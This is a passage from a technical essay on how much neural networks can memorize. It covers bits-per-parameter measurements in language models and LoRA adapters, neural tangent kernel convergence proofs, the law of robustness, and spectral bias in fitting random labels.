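To measure what a trained model has stored, experimenters need data that it can predict only by having stored it. In *How much can language models memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues trained language models on random sequences of tokens (word fragments) rather than ordinary text, because a model can predict much of an ordinary sentence from its general knowledge of the language.

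A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so good predictions shorten the code for a sequence, as they did when Alice sent Bob the CIFAR-10 labels. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) use the same method in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, with sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a model that has stored nothing about a sequence needs at least 704 bits on average to encode it. If training raises the probability of every correct token to one half, the code shrinks to 64 bits, and the model has stored 640 bits. The researchers add up the savings over the training set, counting a sequence as zero if its code is longer than 704 bits. They repeat this with larger training sets until the total stops rising, then divide the total by the number of parameters. As a check, they encode 1,024 random sequences that were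 not used in training, and find savings of less than a quarter of a bit per sequence.

Morris and colleagues found that GPT-style models store about 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters. Doubling the precision doubles the theoretical limit but increased actual storage by less than 10%, so trained models leave most of their theoretical capacity unused. If image classifiers stored labels at a similar rate, which these experiments don't test, storing the random CIFAR-10 labels would take about 46,000 parameters and the ImageNet labels about 3.5 million.

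Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models can store when the data are facts instead of random tokens. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, plus the city where the employer is based. These attributes amount to about 47 bits per person. They then trained models on biographies written in ordinary English sentences. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and shapes. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

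They also tested precision by rounding the parameters after training. Rounding to 8 bits did not reduce how much the network stored, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. This fits the small gain that Morris and colleagues saw from 32-bit parameters. The least significant digits of a trained parameter apparently store almost no information, whereas Vardi's construction depends on every digit.

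### Why the figures differ

Much of the variation comes from the length of training. Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Tan and his co-authors trained all 2.2 million parameters of a model on random sequences, and the measured storage rose from 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps to 3.95 after 256,000, when it was still rising slowly. All such figures are therefore lower bounds on what the parameters could hold.

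The lower estimates come from rather different experiments. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, and found about 0.5 bits per parameter for one-layer models and 1 bit for twelve-layer models. They made some sequences much more frequent than others, as words are in natural language. In their twelve-layer runs, the most common sequence appeared about 4 million times and the rarest only about 42 times, less than half as often as in the experiments behind Allen-Zhu and Li's lower figure. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* reports 0.785 bits per parameter for small transformers trained on random labels.

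Nguyen and colleagues also use a different counting rule, which treats a sequence as fully stored, all 100 bits of it, once the model predicts 90% of its bits correctly. A model can reach that accuracy with as little as 53 bits of information about the sequence, so the rule can overstate storage. It can also understate storage, because sequences that the model has learned less well count as zero bits. The low figure seems more likely to come from the rarity of most sequences than from the counting rule, although nobody has separated the two effects.

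Some of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter may also come from the difference between learning facts and memorizing random tokens. A model that learns biographies has to learn English too, and Allen-Zhu and Li worded each attribute in any of 50 ways.

The number of bits stored per parameter also depends on which parameters are trained. Tan and his co-authors mostly studied LoRA adapters, small sets of new weights that developers train on top of a frozen model. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix it modifies. The larger the inner dimension these two matrices share, called the rank, the more new parameters the adapter has. On the model with 2.2 million parameters, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter. Two of the adapters had about 37,000 parameters each. The one attached to the model's fully connected layers stored 3.06 bits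 per parameter, while the one attached to its attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, stored 2.03.

An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues also suggests that the fully connected layers store memorized sequences. They trained a one-layer model on one set of sequences and then on another, until it had forgotten the first set. They then restored the old fully connected weights but kept the new attention weights. Without further training, the model again predicted the forgotten sequences better than chance.

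Even a single trainable number can greatly change how much a network stores. When Tan and colleagues attached an adapter to a frozen model with random weights, the adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the frozen output layer was too weak to give any token a probability above about 2%, however good the adapter was. Adding one trainable number that scaled up the outputs raised storage to 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than the same adapter stored on a pretrained model. The adapter therefore didn't need any knowledge in the frozen network to store a random table.

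Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that storage grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. They attribute that earlier finding to short training and poorly tuned settings. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts such as "Paris, capital of, France", showing each fact up to 40,000 times, and searched for the narrowest model that got every fact right. For sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The layers' parameter count grows with the square of the width, so it also rose very slowly.

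Basareh and colleagues' count of (log n)² parameters leaves out the embedding table, which holds a separate list of trained numbers for every entity and relation and, in their experiments, grows with the dataset. By the counting bound, (log n)² parameters of fixed precision can't hold n random facts once n is large, so for large datasets the embedding table must hold most of the information. Their criticism of short training is well founded, because training for longer raised the other readings substantially. But their result concerns how narrow the layers can be, and it doesn't show that the total number of parameters can grow more slowly than the lookup table.

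At a fixed width of 8 and with a fixed amount of training, adding layers increased the number of facts a model could store, but less than proportionally. In the theorems, depth makes storage with very few parameters possible. The trained models didn't show that benefit, perhaps because deeper models were harder to train with the same amount of training.

Some of Tan's runs stored nothing. In runs of 16,000 training steps, an adapter with 550,000 parameters, attached to Qwen2.5-0.5B, stored 98% of the bits in 800 sequences, 93% in 1,600, 54% in 3,200 and none in 6,400. The last result is partly explained by the pretrained model, which had been trained on ordinary text and needed 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence. The adapter had to remove an excess of 364 bits from each sequence before any storage counted. Each sequence also appeared only about 160 times, half as often as in the run with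 3,200. An attention adapter on the same model had stored 21% of 1,200 sequences after 4,000 steps but nothing after 8,000, though it did store some with a smaller step size.

The runs that scored zero did so because training failed to find suitable parameter values within 16,000 steps, not because the adapter was too small. Such values existed, since the ones that stored half of 3,200 sequences would score at least as high on any larger set containing those sequences. The extra sequences can't score below zero.

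## Why does gradient descent find a fit to arbitrary labels?

The storage theorems prove that suitable parameter values exist, but some of the adapters above stored nothing because training never found such values. If the network is wide enough, gradient descent finds a fit for any labels. Each training example adds a correction to every step, and when there are many more parameters than examples, these corrections don't have to undo one another. How quickly gradient descent fits the labels depends on how they are assigned to the inputs.

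### A separate correction for each example

Take a network whose output is a single number, and train it to reduce half the sum of its squared errors. Write uᵢ for its output on example i and yᵢ for the label. The gradient of the output on example i is a list with one entry per parameter, which gives the effect on that output of a small change in the parameter. With step size η, one step of gradient descent adds this to the parameters:

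η × [(y₁ − u₁) × gradient 1 + (y₂ − u₂) × gradient 2 + … + (yₙ − uₙ) × gradient n].

Each training example contributes to the gradient descent update the gradient of the network's output on that example, multiplied by the error. Once the network fits an example, that example stops contributing. A label enters the update only through the error on its own example, so the update has the same form whether or not a rule connects the labels.

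Correcting one example can also change the outputs on the others. For a small step, the correction for example j changes the output on example i by η(yⱼ − uⱼ) times the inner product of the two outputs' gradients, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If the gradients are perpendicular, the inner product is zero and the output on example i doesn't change. If they point in similar directions, both outputs move the same way. This helps when both outputs are too low, but hurts when one is too low and the other too high.

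Training can succeed as long as the gradients are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, even if they aren't perpendicular. Gradient descent stops only where the gradients, each weighted by the error on its example, add up to zero. While the gradients stay independent, this happens only when every error is zero, so training can't settle at a point where some label is still wrong.

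The argument needs at least as many parameters as outputs to fit, because at most P lists of P numbers can be independent. The small Inception network that fitted random labels had about 33 parameters per CIFAR-10 image. It computed ten class scores for each image, so it had about 3.3 parameters per output.

### The kernel matrix

The inner products of all pairs of gradients form an n × n table called the kernel matrix, H. The underlying function is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Entry Hᵢⱼ measures how much a training step on example j changes the output on example i. If e is the list of all n errors, a small step changes e to approximately e − ηHe.

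*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) studies a two-layer ReLU network with m hidden neurons. Each neuron starts with random Gaussian first-layer weights and a random output weight of +1 or −1. Training changes only the first-layer weights. The network's output is divided by √m, and all inputs have length 1.

In this network, a neuron's part of the gradient is the input x itself, up to sign and the factor √m, if the neuron is active on x, and zero otherwise. The inner product of two gradients is therefore xᵢ·xⱼ times the share of neurons that are active on both inputs. A neuron is active on an input if its weights point to that input's side of the origin. For two inputs at an angle θ, a fraction (π − θ)/2π of all directions lies on both sides at once. With many random neurons, the share comes close to this fraction, which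 gives

Hᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ (π − arccos(xᵢ·xⱼ)) / 2π.

An input paired with itself gives ½, and two perpendicular inputs give 0. The formula contains the inputs but not the labels.

### Convergence whatever the labels

If the errors form an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, a step multiplies all of them by 1 − ηλ. They shrink while keeping their proportions, and they shrink faster when λ is larger. The smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, is positive exactly when the gradients are linearly independent.

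Du and colleagues prove that λ₀ is positive if no two inputs are parallel. (Two identical inputs give an eigenvalue of zero, as they should, since no function can give them different labels.) Their main theorem adds that if m is at least of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), then with probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights,

squared error at time t ≤ e^(−λ₀t) × squared error at the start.

Time is continuous here, as if the steps were infinitely small. With a finite step size η, each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2, provided η is at most of order λ₀/n². The theorem's only condition on the labels is that they are bounded, so it covers the true labels, random labels and the last digits of the pixel sums.

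The difficulty in the proof is that H changes during training, because neurons switch on or off for some inputs as their weights move. Du and colleagues deal with this in three steps:

1. In a wide network, the starting H is close to the formula above.
2. If every neuron's weights stay close to where they began, few neurons switch, and the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2.
3. While it stays above λ₀/2, the error shrinks geometrically, so the corrections soon become tiny and no neuron's weights move further than order n/(λ₀√m).

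The distance in the third step shrinks as m grows, because more neurons contribute to the change in the network's output. With four times as many neurons, each needs to move only half as far. For large enough m, the weights stay within the limits that the second step requires, which completes the argument.

### The labels set the speed

This theorem gives every labeling the same guarantee, based on the slowest pattern, so it can't explain why random labels take longer to fit than true ones. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, obtained a result that depends on the labels. They start with very small weights, so the first outputs are close to zero and the first errors are close to the labels themselves. Each step multiplies the list of errors by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix,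 which changes nothing. After k steps, then,

loss ≈ ½‖(I − ηH)^k y‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries.

Any list of n labels is a sum of perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ, in amounts vᵢ·y. Since a step multiplies the part along vᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ, the loss after k steps is about

½ [(1 − ηλ₁)^2k (v₁·y)² + … + (1 − ηλₙ)^2k (vₙ·y)²].

The error along each eigenvector therefore shrinks at its own rate. Reducing the error along vᵢ to 1% of its initial value takes about 4.6/(ηλᵢ) steps. Two labelings of the same images can take very different numbers of steps to fit, depending on how much of each labeling lies along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

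For two perpendicular inputs, H has ½ on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so both eigenvalues are 0.5. If the inner product of the inputs is instead 0.99, they are about 8 degrees apart and the off-diagonal entries are 0.473. One eigenvector then corresponds to equal errors on the two inputs and has eigenvalue 0.5 + 0.473 = 0.973. The other corresponds to equal and opposite errors and has eigenvalue 0.5 − 0.473 = 0.027. The table gives the number of steps needed to reduce the error to 1% when η = 0.01 and the labels are +1 or −1.

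| Inputs | Labels | Eigenvalue | Steps to 1% error | Distance the weights move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| perpendicular | equal or opposite | 0.5 | 920 | 2.0 |
| inner product 0.99 | equal | 0.973 | 470 | 1.4 |
| inner product 0.99 | opposite | 0.027 | 16,900 | 8.6 |

On the near-identical pair, the network fits opposite labels about 36 times more slowly than equal ones. The two gradients are almost the same, so corrections in the same direction add up, while opposite corrections nearly cancel and leave only the small difference between the gradients to fit the labels. Yet two bits are enough to specify any labelling of two points with +1 or −1. The difference in speed comes from how the labels relate to the inputs, which the length of the label list doesn't reflect.

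Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, show that as two inputs move closer together, the small eigenvalue falls in proportion to the angle between them. If the labels come from a smooth function, one whose steepest slope (its Lipschitz constant) is limited, the difference between the two labels also falls in proportion to the angle, and the square of that difference falls faster. The labels from a smooth rule therefore have very little component along the slow pattern, however many coefficients the rule has. Labels from coin tosses differ half the time, no matter how close the inputs are.

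### True, random and worst-case labels

Arora and colleagues tested the formula on the first two classes of MNIST and the first two of CIFAR, using 10,000 training images from each dataset. They labelled one class +1 and the other −1, computed H, and trained a network with 10,000 hidden neurons on all the images at once.

In both datasets, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest fell off quickly. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Random labels were spread almost evenly across all the eigenvectors, as expected, because they are no more likely to align with one than with another. Gradient descent also fit the true labels faster, as the formula predicts.

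The third set of labels was the eigenvector of H with the smallest eigenvalue. This is the worst case according to the formula, and training was indeed slow. The labels are real numbers, not +1 and −1, but the theory allows that. Their description is short, because a few lines of code can compute H from the images and then the eigenvector to any desired precision. Random labels for the same 10,000 images have a much longer description, about 10,000 bits, but are faster to fit according to the formula.

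Marreddy and Liu measured the shares more finely in two five-layer networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, using batches of 100 CIFAR-10 images. Apart from the few largest eigenvalues, the true labels' share along an eigenvector was roughly proportional to the square of its eigenvalue, so an eigenvector with a tenth of the eigenvalue had about a hundredth of the share. Their theorem for close pairs predicts the same exponent, but it guarantees only one such eigenvector in a larger dataset.

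They also compared predictions with the actual training of a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The guarantee based on the smallest eigenvalue was an almost flat line, while the actual loss fell quickly. A formula that uses all the eigenvalues followed the actual curve closely. It assumes that the share of the starting error along each eigenvector is proportional to its eigenvalue, and the measurements roughly support this. The starting error includes the untrained network's outputs.

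### Predicting the test error from the labels

The same quantities predict whether the network will generalize. Arora and colleagues prove that training moves the weights a total distance of about √(yᵀH⁻¹y), where

yᵀH⁻¹y = (v₁·y)²/λ₁ + … + (vₙ·y)²/λₙ.

The weights must move far to fit labels along slow eigenvectors, because the formula for the distance has those eigenvectors' small eigenvalues in the denominator. The last column of the table above gives this distance for two points.

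A network that stays close to its starting weights can't match many lists of coin tosses. The Rademacher complexity of all networks within distance B of the start is about B/√(2n), and the test error exceeds the training error by at most about twice that. With B = √(yᵀH⁻¹y) and a training error of zero, the test error is at most about

√(2yᵀH⁻¹y / n),

plus a term that shrinks as n grows. The width of the network doesn't appear. Unlike the bounds that the random-label experiments ruled out, this one takes the labels into account, and anyone can calculate it before training starts.

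For random labels of +1 and −1, the average of yᵀH⁻¹y is the sum of all the 1/λᵢ. The eigenvalues add up to n/2 because every diagonal entry of H is ½, so their reciprocals add up to at least 2n. The measure is then typically 2 or more, whatever the images, so the bound gives no guarantee. When Arora and colleagues replaced a growing portion of the true labels with random ones, the measure rose almost in step with the test error.

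Marreddy and Liu found label shares proportional to the squares of the eigenvalues. For such labels, each term (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ is proportional to λᵢ, so the smallest eigenvalues contribute almost nothing. The measure is therefore small for labels that vary slowly across similar images. The formula doesn't include the length of the shortest program for the labels, although labels for which the measure is small may often have short programs too.

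### How wide does the network have to be?

The proofs require impractically large widths. For 10,000 images, n⁶ is 10²⁴ neurons, before multiplying by 1/λ₀⁴, and the sharper theorem of Arora and colleagues requires n⁷. Their experiments matched the predicted pattern with 10,000 neurons, so the requirement seems to reflect the method of proof more than the behaviour of networks. Du and colleagues used only the simplest probability bounds and expected better ones to reduce the required width.

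Later proofs require far fewer parameters. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, show that for typical inputs, a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function needs only about n² parameters, where n is the number of training examples. For CIFAR-10, that is 2.5 billion, ignoring constants. Their proof for ReLU networks requires more. They note that in practice gradient descent seems to succeed once the number of parameters exceeds the number of examples by a constant factor, and *Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets can Memorize Training Data Efficiently* (2019) gives a proof for networks of about that size. *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020) shows that the smallest eigenvalue in a two-layer network is bounded away from zero when the parameters outnumber the examples by a logarithmic factor.

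Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, extend this to deep networks of realistic size. About n parameters between the last two hidden layers are enough, apart from logarithmic factors, and the layers can have as few as about √n neurons. Gradient descent then fits any labels, but only from unrealistic starting weights. The neurons of the last hidden layer come in pairs that cancel, so the network's initial output is exactly zero, and the variance of the output weights is d³n² times its usual value, where d is the number of input coordinates. For CIFAR-10, that factor is about 7 × 10¹⁹. With such large output weights, tiny changes in the earlier layers are enough to fit the labels, so the network stays near its starting weights.

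Some results require even less width. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) cites one, for a loss designed for classification, in which the width grows only as a power of log n. Classification is easier because the output only has to fall on the right side of a threshold, as Bombari and colleagues point out. But such results assume a margin between the classes and guarantee generalization as well as a fit, so they can't hold for random labels at the same width.

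### Networks that change their features

A nearly constant H means that the hidden neurons keep responding to almost the same inputs as they did at random initialization. Training only changes how the network combines these features. *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties of Two-layer Neural Network* (E, Ma and Wu, 2019) proves that this remains true when both layers of a very wide network are trained. The training error falls exponentially for any labels, but throughout training the network computes almost the same function as a model with fixed random features. It generalizes only if the target function suits those features. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) calls the absence of feature learning the theory's most widely discussed shortcoming.

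Practical networks change their features even on random labels, as when the first-layer weights aligned with the principal components of the images. Yilmaz and Heckel (2020), in *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators*, warn that the theory's extreme widths may not describe networks in use, but they find that such networks still fit correct labels faster than wrong ones, as predicted. They trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on 426,500 small photographs from keyword searches, about half of them wrongly labelled. After about 30 epochs, the network fitted almost all of a correctly labelled subset but only about 65% of the whole set, which implies that it had fitted roughly 30% of the wrong labels. Marreddy and Liu likewise found that the relation between labels and eigenvalues persisted throughout training in networks of ordinary width, where H can change.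 So the theory's account of which labels are fitted quickly seems to apply to more networks than the proofs cover.

Convergence is harder to prove once H changes substantially, and much less is known about that case, according to *Feature Learning Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025). *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) proves convergence in one such case, with both layers trained and starting weights of any scale. If the inputs are nearly perpendicular, 4 ln(n/ε) hidden neurons are enough to fit any non-zero labels with probability at least 1 − ε.

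Dana and colleagues track individual neurons instead of relying on a fixed H. Each example needs at least one neuron that is active on it and has an output weight of the right sign. A random neuron meets both conditions with probability ¼, so the chance that none of p neurons does is (¾)^p, and a logarithmic number of neurons is enough to cover every example. They prove that, under their conditions, at least one neuron then stays active on each example for the rest of training, and the loss falls to zero. The output weights must start at least as large as the neurons' input weights, which keeps the output weights from changing sign.

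For 50,000 examples and ε = 1%, this gives 62 neurons. But random inputs are close enough to perpendicular only if they have about n² coordinates, or 2.5 billion here, so the network still has far more parameters than examples. By the same rule, the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image would be enough for only about 55 images, ignoring constants. Crowded inputs can prevent a fit, as the next section explains.

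*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) covers much more realistic networks, including multi-layer transformers, as long as they have smooth activation functions and meet a width condition. From almost every starting point, gradient descent with ordinary step sizes gets close to a stationary point, where the slope of the loss is zero. Wang also proves that stationary points are global minima, except in a set of parameters with zero volume. This resembles the earlier argument that independent gradients can't cancel while errors remain, but it doesn't require the network to stay near its starting point.

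However, Wang's theorem gives a weaker guarantee about speed. The quantity that guarantees progress depends on the parameters that training passes through, and it can be very small near the exceptional set. The theorem therefore has no counterpart to λ₀, and it doesn't predict which of two labelings the network will fit first.

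## When are random labels hard to fit?

Random labels are hard to fit when the inputs lie close together. Coin tosses give two similar inputs different labels half the time, and the closer those inputs are, the steeper a function must be to match the labels. Most CIFAR-10 photographs are not close together, so a function can match random labels for them without being very steep. The idea that smooth functions are easy to learn is therefore consistent with the finding that networks fitted random labels for CIFAR-10 in only about three times as many epochs as the true ones.

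### Crowded inputs and distant inputs

Take 50,000 evenly spaced points on the interval from 0 to 1, and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Neighbouring points are 0.00002 apart, and about half of the neighbouring pairs have opposite labels. A function that fits these labels has to change by 2 between the points of each opposite pair, which takes a slope of about 100,000, and it has to do this about 25,000 times.

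Now suppose the 50,000 points lie at random on a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image. Two random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, because their inner product is a sum of thousands of small positive and negative terms that almost cancel. Perpendicular points on this sphere are √2, or about 1.41, apart, and practically all of the 1.25 billion pairs are between 1.33 and 1.49 apart.

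A fairly gentle function can match any labels on these points. It consists of a cone centered on each point, with a radius of 0.66 and a height of +1 or −1 to match the label. The cones don't overlap, because no two points are closer than 1.33, and their slope is 1/0.66, or about 1.5. The slope needed to fit the same coin tosses has fallen from 100,000 to 1.5. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) uses a similar sum of bumps to show that a gentle function can fit any labels on random points in high dimensions.

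Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cover the cases in between. They consider n inputs within distance 1 of the origin in d dimensions, with labels that are partly noise. A function fits below the noise level if its average squared error on the training set is smaller than the noise alone would cause, so it must have stored some of the noise. Any such function has a slope of at least order n^(1/d), however many parameters it has. The exponent reflects how much room there is, since halving the spacing between points in d dimensions takes about 2^d times as many points. For 50,000 inputs, ignoring constants, the bound is:

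| Dimensions | Minimum slope, n^(1/d) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 224 |
| 3 | 37 |
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1.1 |
| 3,072 | 1.004 |

Most of the crowding disappears by ten dimensions. This matters because photographs are not random points and vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates that put the effective dimension of two image collections at slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. Even in that few dimensions, the images would be well separated.

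Direct measurements on images support this. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) compared images from different classes, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. Any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in at least one colour value. In SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the minimum is 0.094 after removing three examples, including a duplicated image with conflicting labels.

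*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) reports that fitting the CIFAR-10 labels requires a slope of 0.36, while an ordinary trained network has an estimated slope of 13.70. Trained networks can therefore be far steeper than their data require. But both papers used the true labels. Random labels also differ between similar photographs of the same class, so fitting them probably requires a steeper function than these figures suggest.

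### How many parameters a gentle fit needs

The cones need a list of all the inputs and labels, which is n(d + 1) numbers, or about 154 million for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. Bubeck and Sellke prove that a gentle fit can't use many fewer. Their theorem, the law of robustness, has three assumptions:

- the function depends smoothly on its p parameters, and the parameters are not extremely large;
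- the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a limited slope takes nearly the same value on almost all of them;
- the labels contain some noise that the inputs don't determine.

With high probability, every function that fits below the noise level then has a steepest slope of at least about

(ε/σ) √(nd/p),

where σ² is the noise level and ε is how far the average squared error falls below it. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

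The proof is another counting argument. Consider a function with slope L, chosen before the coin tosses. By isoperimetry, either values near +1 or values near −1 must be rare, with a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²). To match n coin tosses, the function has to take both values about n/2 times, so the probability that it matches them is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors, so p has to be at least about nd/L² for one of them to match the tosses.

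A network with about nd parameters can therefore fit the noise with a slope that stays bounded as the dataset grows, while one with about n parameters needs a slope of about √d, or 55 for CIFAR-10. The small Inception network had 1.65 million parameters, or 1/93 of nd. If the images satisfied the assumptions, it would need a slope of roughly √93, or about 10, to fit the random labels, compared with 1.5 for the cones. The law sets a minimum slope for a fit, but it doesn't prevent a small network from finding a steeper one. Weight decay may have stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels because it tends to keep slopes low.

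Recent work extends the law of robustness. Bubeck and Sellke had shown that three-layer networks can violate this law if their weights can be arbitrarily large. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that two-layer ReLU networks can't, however large their weights. To fit the data with m hidden neurons, they need a slope at least of order √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor. Fitting the data with a small slope therefore takes about one neuron per example. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) relaxes the conditions on the inputs and extends the law to networks with several outputs and to data in which each input depends on the one before. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a similar requirement of about nd parameters for classifiers to give stable answers under small changes to the input.

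The factor of d depends on isoperimetry. For arbitrary inputs in a bounded space, Wu and his co-authors can prove only that the slope is at least of order √(n/p), which leaves open whether about n parameters are enough for a gentle fit. Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee a gentle fit either. Peter cites a result that models of any size with fixed random features remain sensitive to small changes in the input.

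In robust memorization, a related task, the network must give the right label throughout a ball around each training input. *The Cost of Robustness* expresses the difficulty as a ratio ρ, the radius of the balls divided by half the smallest distance between inputs with different labels. At ρ = 1, two balls with different labels would touch. If ρ is below 1/(5n√d), about √n parameters are enough, as in ordinary memorization. But for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, that threshold is less than one in ten million.

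At ρ = ½, by contrast, some datasets of this size require at least 768 neurons in the first hidden layer, which means 2.4 million weights in that layer alone. The paper's construction uses on the order of nd²ρ⁴ parameters, or about 30 billion, so the gap between the lower and upper bounds is wide.

### Gradient descent fits slow waves first

These theorems concern which functions exist. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) points out about a similar result that the existence of a gentle function doesn't show how easy it is to learn. To study training, researchers split the target function into waves of different frequencies, as a sound can be split into pitches. Networks tend to fit the low-frequency waves first, which is called spectral bias.

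Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten sine waves. The waves completed 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between 0 and 1. During 80,000 training steps, the network learned the waves roughly in order from slowest to fastest, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest. Small random changes to the trained parameters also degraded the fast waves more than the slow ones.

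*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) uses the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix to calculate how fast networks fit waves of different frequencies. For inputs spread evenly around a circle, a wave with k cycles has an eigenvalue roughly proportional to 1/k², so the time needed to fit it grows as k². Experiments with shallow and deep networks gave exponents between 1.94 and 2.15. On the surface of an ordinary sphere, the time grew roughly as k³.

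In one demonstration, a network learned the sum of a wave with 4 cycles and one with 14. It fitted the slow wave after 50 epochs but took about 22,000 to fit the whole function. That is 440 times as long, whereas the k² rule predicts about 12 times. Some of the difference may come from how fitting was measured, since the k² measurements stopped when 5% of the error remained, while the 22,000 epochs ran until the network fitted the full function.

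Coin-toss labels on evenly spaced points contain, on average, equal amounts of every frequency. With 50,000 points on a circle, the fastest wave has 25,000 cycles. If the k² rule held that far, fitting this wave would take 625 million times as many steps as fitting a wave with one cycle. About half of the labels' variation is in waves with more than 12,500 cycles, and each of these would take at least 156 million times as many steps as the one-cycle wave.

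For 50,000 random points on the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives a kernel matrix with ½ on the diagonal and entries of at most about 0.03 in absolute value elsewhere. By a rough calculation, its largest eigenvalue is only about 30 times its smallest, so no pattern of labels is extremely slow to fit. Gradient descent can therefore fit 50,000 random labels fairly quickly on the sphere, while on the circle it would practically never finish, even though the labels are random bits in both cases and almost certainly can't be compressed much. This agrees with the earlier finding that networks began to fit random labels sooner on noise images than on photographs.

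*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) also found spectral bias in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But changes to training that improved CIFAR-10 test accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall, and lower frequencies only near the images of each class. A good classifier is apparently smooth near the images but can change quickly elsewhere.

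### Moving the inputs apart

In practice, crowded inputs make it hard for a network to store a single picture. The network takes a pixel's two coordinates and must return its colour, so all its inputs lie close together in a square. In *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) trained such networks on a quarter of the pixels in each picture and tested them on the rest. Plain networks produced blurry pictures.

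The remedy, called Fourier features, changes only the inputs. Before the pixel's position v enters the network, the computer replaces it with many pairs of numbers,

cos(2πb·v) and sin(2πb·v),

each with a different frequency b. Tancik and colleagues used 256 random frequencies, so the two coordinates became 512. Nearby pixels now differ strongly in the pairs with high frequencies. The standard score for picture quality rose from 19.3 to 25.6 decibels for photographs and from 18.4 to 30.5 for images of text. Every 10 decibels means a tenfold smaller squared error, so the errors shrank by factors of roughly 4 and 16.

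The range of frequencies has to suit the picture. If the frequencies are too low, the network learns fine detail very slowly or not at all. If they are too high, it fits the training pixels but does worse on the pixels between them. Tancik and colleagues found that the spread of the random frequencies mattered much more than the shape of the distribution they were drawn from.

Fourier features should also help with the coin-toss labels on the line, although Tancik and colleagues didn't try this. If the random frequencies have a standard deviation of 25,000 cycles, the encoding makes even neighbouring points almost perpendicular, much like random points in several hundred dimensions. According to the kernel calculation, gradient descent should then fit the labels far faster, even though the labels and their order along the line haven't changed.

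Bending the line can have a similar effect. Rahaman and colleagues placed 1,000 inputs along a closed curve in the plane and trained a network to fit waves that ran along it. The curve was either a circle or a flower shape, and the waves became easier to learn as the number of petals grew. With 20 petals, the curve is about 6.5 times as long as the circle, so a wave that completes the same number of cycles along it can vary more slowly across the plane.

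More recently, *Neural Redshift*, by Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, examined how much of the preference for slowly varying functions comes from the network's design, using untrained networks with random weights. Nearly all of the ReLU networks computed slowly varying functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. Networks with other activation functions, such as tanh (a smooth S-shaped curve) or sine waves, computed more rapidly varying functions as their weights grew. Some of the preference therefore exists before training, and a different design can remove it.

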